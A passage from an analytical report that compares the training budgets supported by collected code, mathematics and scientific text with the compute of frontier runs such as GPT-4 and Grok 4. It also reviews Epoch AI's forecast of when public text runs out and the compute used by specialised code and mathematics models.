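A developer can also make up for missing text with a larger model. Trained once on all the collected text, such a model could match a compute-optimal run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP but would use about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that this approach can match compute-optimal runs up to about 100 times the original budget before progress levels off. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the limit is about 50 times.

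### When the largest training runs passed these budgets

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (likely range four to six), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, compute grows sixteenfold in about 1.7 years, compared with two years at fourfold annual growth.

The table compares the training budgets at 20 tokens per parameter with those of some of the largest known runs. The figures for GPT-3 and Google's PaLM are calculated from their sizes and training tokens, and the others are estimates by Epoch AI.

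| Date | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Budgets passed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | All openly licensed text, used once; collected papers, books and web mathematics, used once |
| April 2022 | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | All openly licensed text, with repeats at full value |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | All collected text, used once |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | All collected text, under every assumption above |
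| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | No others |

In December 2023, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, trained with about 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly reached the half-value budget for all collected text. GPT-4 had already passed every budget calculated for that text at 150 tokens per parameter.

The dates are approximate because some developers publish too little for a direct calculation of training compute. Epoch AI infers compute for those models from test scores, and when it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Even so, dozens of models have exceeded the budget needed to train on all of The Stack v3 once. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP.

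Matching Grok 4's compute at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 41 trillion useful tokens, or 7.5 times all the collected text. At 150 tokens per parameter, it would take 112 trillion, or about 20 times the collected text.

The budget exceeds Grok 4's only under very generous assumptions. By the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, 16 epochs on all the collected text would support about 10²⁷ FLOP, but later work suggests that so many passes would do harm, especially with code. Another option is to keep every file left in The Stack v3 after near-deduplication, about 30 trillion tokens, without quality filtering. With four epochs at half value, that would support about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but most of the additional text would be data files and web page code that the filters removed for good reason.

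If the record had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have passed both budgets by spring 2026. It is hard to tell whether it did, because developers usually keep their training compute secret. An Epoch AI overview that includes polling data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a forecasting question about whether anyone will train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027.

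### Smaller runs at the frontier

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that outsiders had overestimated the compute used in its training runs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some took considerably less. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms.

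backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure also covers the training that follows pretraining, so the pretraining runs must have been smaller still. In a reply on the same page, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with the largest Claude models exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP.

A compute-optimal run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion useful tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. All the collected text provides about 19 trillion if repeated text counts half as much as new text and generated text is included. So a developer could just about match the compute of a typical 2026 Claude model without running out of technical text, if code needs no more tokens per parameter than prose. At 150 tokens per parameter, the developer would need 50 trillion.

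A developer that trained only on technical text might not match Anthropic's model even with the same compute. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and some of that efficiency may come from its choice of text, which this developer could not copy.

Other evidence shows that a company's compute can grow at a different rate from its training runs. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of a developer's compute goes to experiments and to running finished models. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

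### The forecast for all public text

The Epoch AI forecast mentioned earlier applies the same reasoning to the whole public web. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) compares the stock of public human-written text with the growth of training sets.

The stock of web text was estimated by multiplying the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by an average of 7,000 bytes of text per page and dividing by 4 bytes per token. Each figure is uncertain, and combining their ranges gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

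They then assumed, based on experiments with filtering, that developers can use 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. They also assumed that training on the remaining text repeatedly makes it worth three to five times as much. These two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of a few hundred trillion tokens.

The demand forecast is the average of two projections. One extends the historical growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year, from roughly 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other projects the compute of the largest training run and converts it to tokens with D = √(20C/6), the formula used here with k = 20. In the median case, demand overtakes supply in 2028, at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers instead use 100 tokens per parameter to get smaller, cheaper models, the text runs out a year earlier, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

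The compute part of this forecast has held up fairly well so far. Grok 4 used a hundredth of the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and at fivefold growth a year, the largest run would reach that level in about May 2028. Growth may slow before then, because the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year and Epoch AI expects it to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If run length stopped growing at the start of 2027 and nothing else sped up to compensate, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and the largest run would reach that level in autumn 2028.

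Training sets have grown more slowly than the historical trend implied. At 2.4-fold growth a year, they would go from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 58 trillion in 2026, while recent open-weight models used 15 to 40 trillion. Closed models may use more, but no known model comes close to the effective stock, so the earliest date in the forecast, 2026, now looks unlikely. Developers also did not use all public text by 2025, as they would have in Epoch AI's scenario with 100 times the usual number of tokens per parameter.

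Pretraining loss provides a further, weaker check. If a shortage of text were already holding back general models, their loss should be falling more slowly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that loss has kept falling at Anthropic and has begun falling much faster at OpenAI. However, part of OpenAI's acceleration may be delayed progress. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then combined two years of research with compute it had not yet used. If so, OpenAI's loss curve is little evidence about the supply of text.

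Technical text runs out sooner because there is much less of it. If four epochs count at full value, all the collected technical text amounts to 22 trillion tokens, compared with about 400 trillion in the forecast for 2028. The corresponding training budgets differ by a factor of about 360, which takes a little over three and a half years to cover at fivefold growth per year. This fits the timeline above, in which the largest run passed the technical budget in early 2025.

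### Budgets of specialised models

Few developers need to match the compute of the largest training runs. JetBrains argues that a useful specialist model can be small, and the compute used to train existing code, mathematics and science models supports that view. The table gives estimates of training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Result | General text |
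|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 120 billion parameters (2022) | 3.2 × 10²³ | 20.4% on MATH | 1% filtered web pages, plus reference works |
| StarCoder2, 15 billion (2024) | 3.7 × 10²³ | 46.3% on Python problems | Bug discussions, documentation and other prose |
| AlphaProof's network, 3 billion (2024) | 5.4 × 10²¹ for one pass through its pretraining text | Silver-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad, with a separate geometry system | None reported in pretraining, but Gemini translated its practice problems |
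| Mellum, 4 billion (2025) | 9.6 × 10²² | Code completion within half a second for 90% of requests | Wikipedia |
| daVinci-LLM, 3 billion (2026) | 1.4 × 10²³ | 62.8% on MATH | General web pages |

The figure for AlphaProof leaves out its practice on formal problems, which took much more compute. The other models used about 10²³ to 4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what Grok 4 used. All the openly licensed text, repeated four times at half value, would support a training run of 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter.

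Small models usually train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, though, so this comparison makes the supply look better than it is. StarCoder2's largest model trained on 4.1 trillion tokens. A copy trained on the 600 billion openly licensed tokens would need about seven epochs to reach that total. The rough adjustment for code in the section on repetition implies that, at this model's ratio of tokens to parameters, the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one after about six to eight epochs. The copy would probably be somewhat worse than the original, but still usable.

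Galactica is the best evidence that technical text can make up for a lack of compute. PaLM used about eight times as much compute but scored 8.8% on the MATH competition problems, less than half of Galactica's 20.4%. DaVinci-LLM later did much better than both with less than half of Galactica's compute, but its training data included general web text and many generated questions similar to those in the test.

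None of these models shows what a large model could do if it trained only on human-written mathematics, science and code. Galactica comes closest, and its score is low by current standards. AlphaProof achieved far more, but it worked in a formal language where a computer could check each attempt.

Better training methods could make the smaller budgets more useful. Magic says it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about half of GPT-3's training compute, which would cost about $500,000 on current chips. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size needs about 720 billion tokens, slightly more than all the openly licensed text. Magic then used ten times as much compute and says the resulting model outperformed every open base model in tests of text prediction. At the same ratio, that larger run would need about 2.3 trillion tokens, less than half of The Stack v3.

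Magic's method might use more tokens per parameter than this, and might not work as well on a narrower corpus. If it does work as well, the amount of text would be a much smaller obstacle than the comparison with Grok 4 suggests.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time from a baseline that uses all the collected text once, at 20 tokens per parameter. For generated text, the baseline already includes four epochs at half value. The last column converts each change into years of fivefold annual growth.

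| Change | Effect on the budget | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only openly licensed text | 84 times smaller | 2.8 |
| Keep only the code that *UltraData-Code* selected, plus all other text | 45 times smaller | 2.4 |
| Four epochs, with repeats at full value | 16 times larger | 1.7 |
| Use 150 tokens per parameter | 7.5 times smaller | 1.3 |
| Four epochs, with repeats at half value | 6.25 times larger | 1.1 |
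| Add generated text worth one copy of the corpus | 2 times larger | 0.4 |
| Add every paper in OpenAlex | 1.6 times larger | 0.3 |

The rules for including code have the largest effect. A developer gains more by accepting files with no licence than by training for four epochs, even if every repeat is worth as much as fresh text. Papers behind paywalls add little to the total, although they would matter a great deal to a model trained mainly on science.

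The choice of target model matters more than any single change in the table, because Grok 4 used about 1,350 times as much compute as the largest StarCoder2 model. Even with four epochs at half value, all the collected text is enough for only about a ninth of Grok 4's budget. Two epochs of the openly licensed text are enough for a model with StarCoder2's budget and 20 tokens per parameter.
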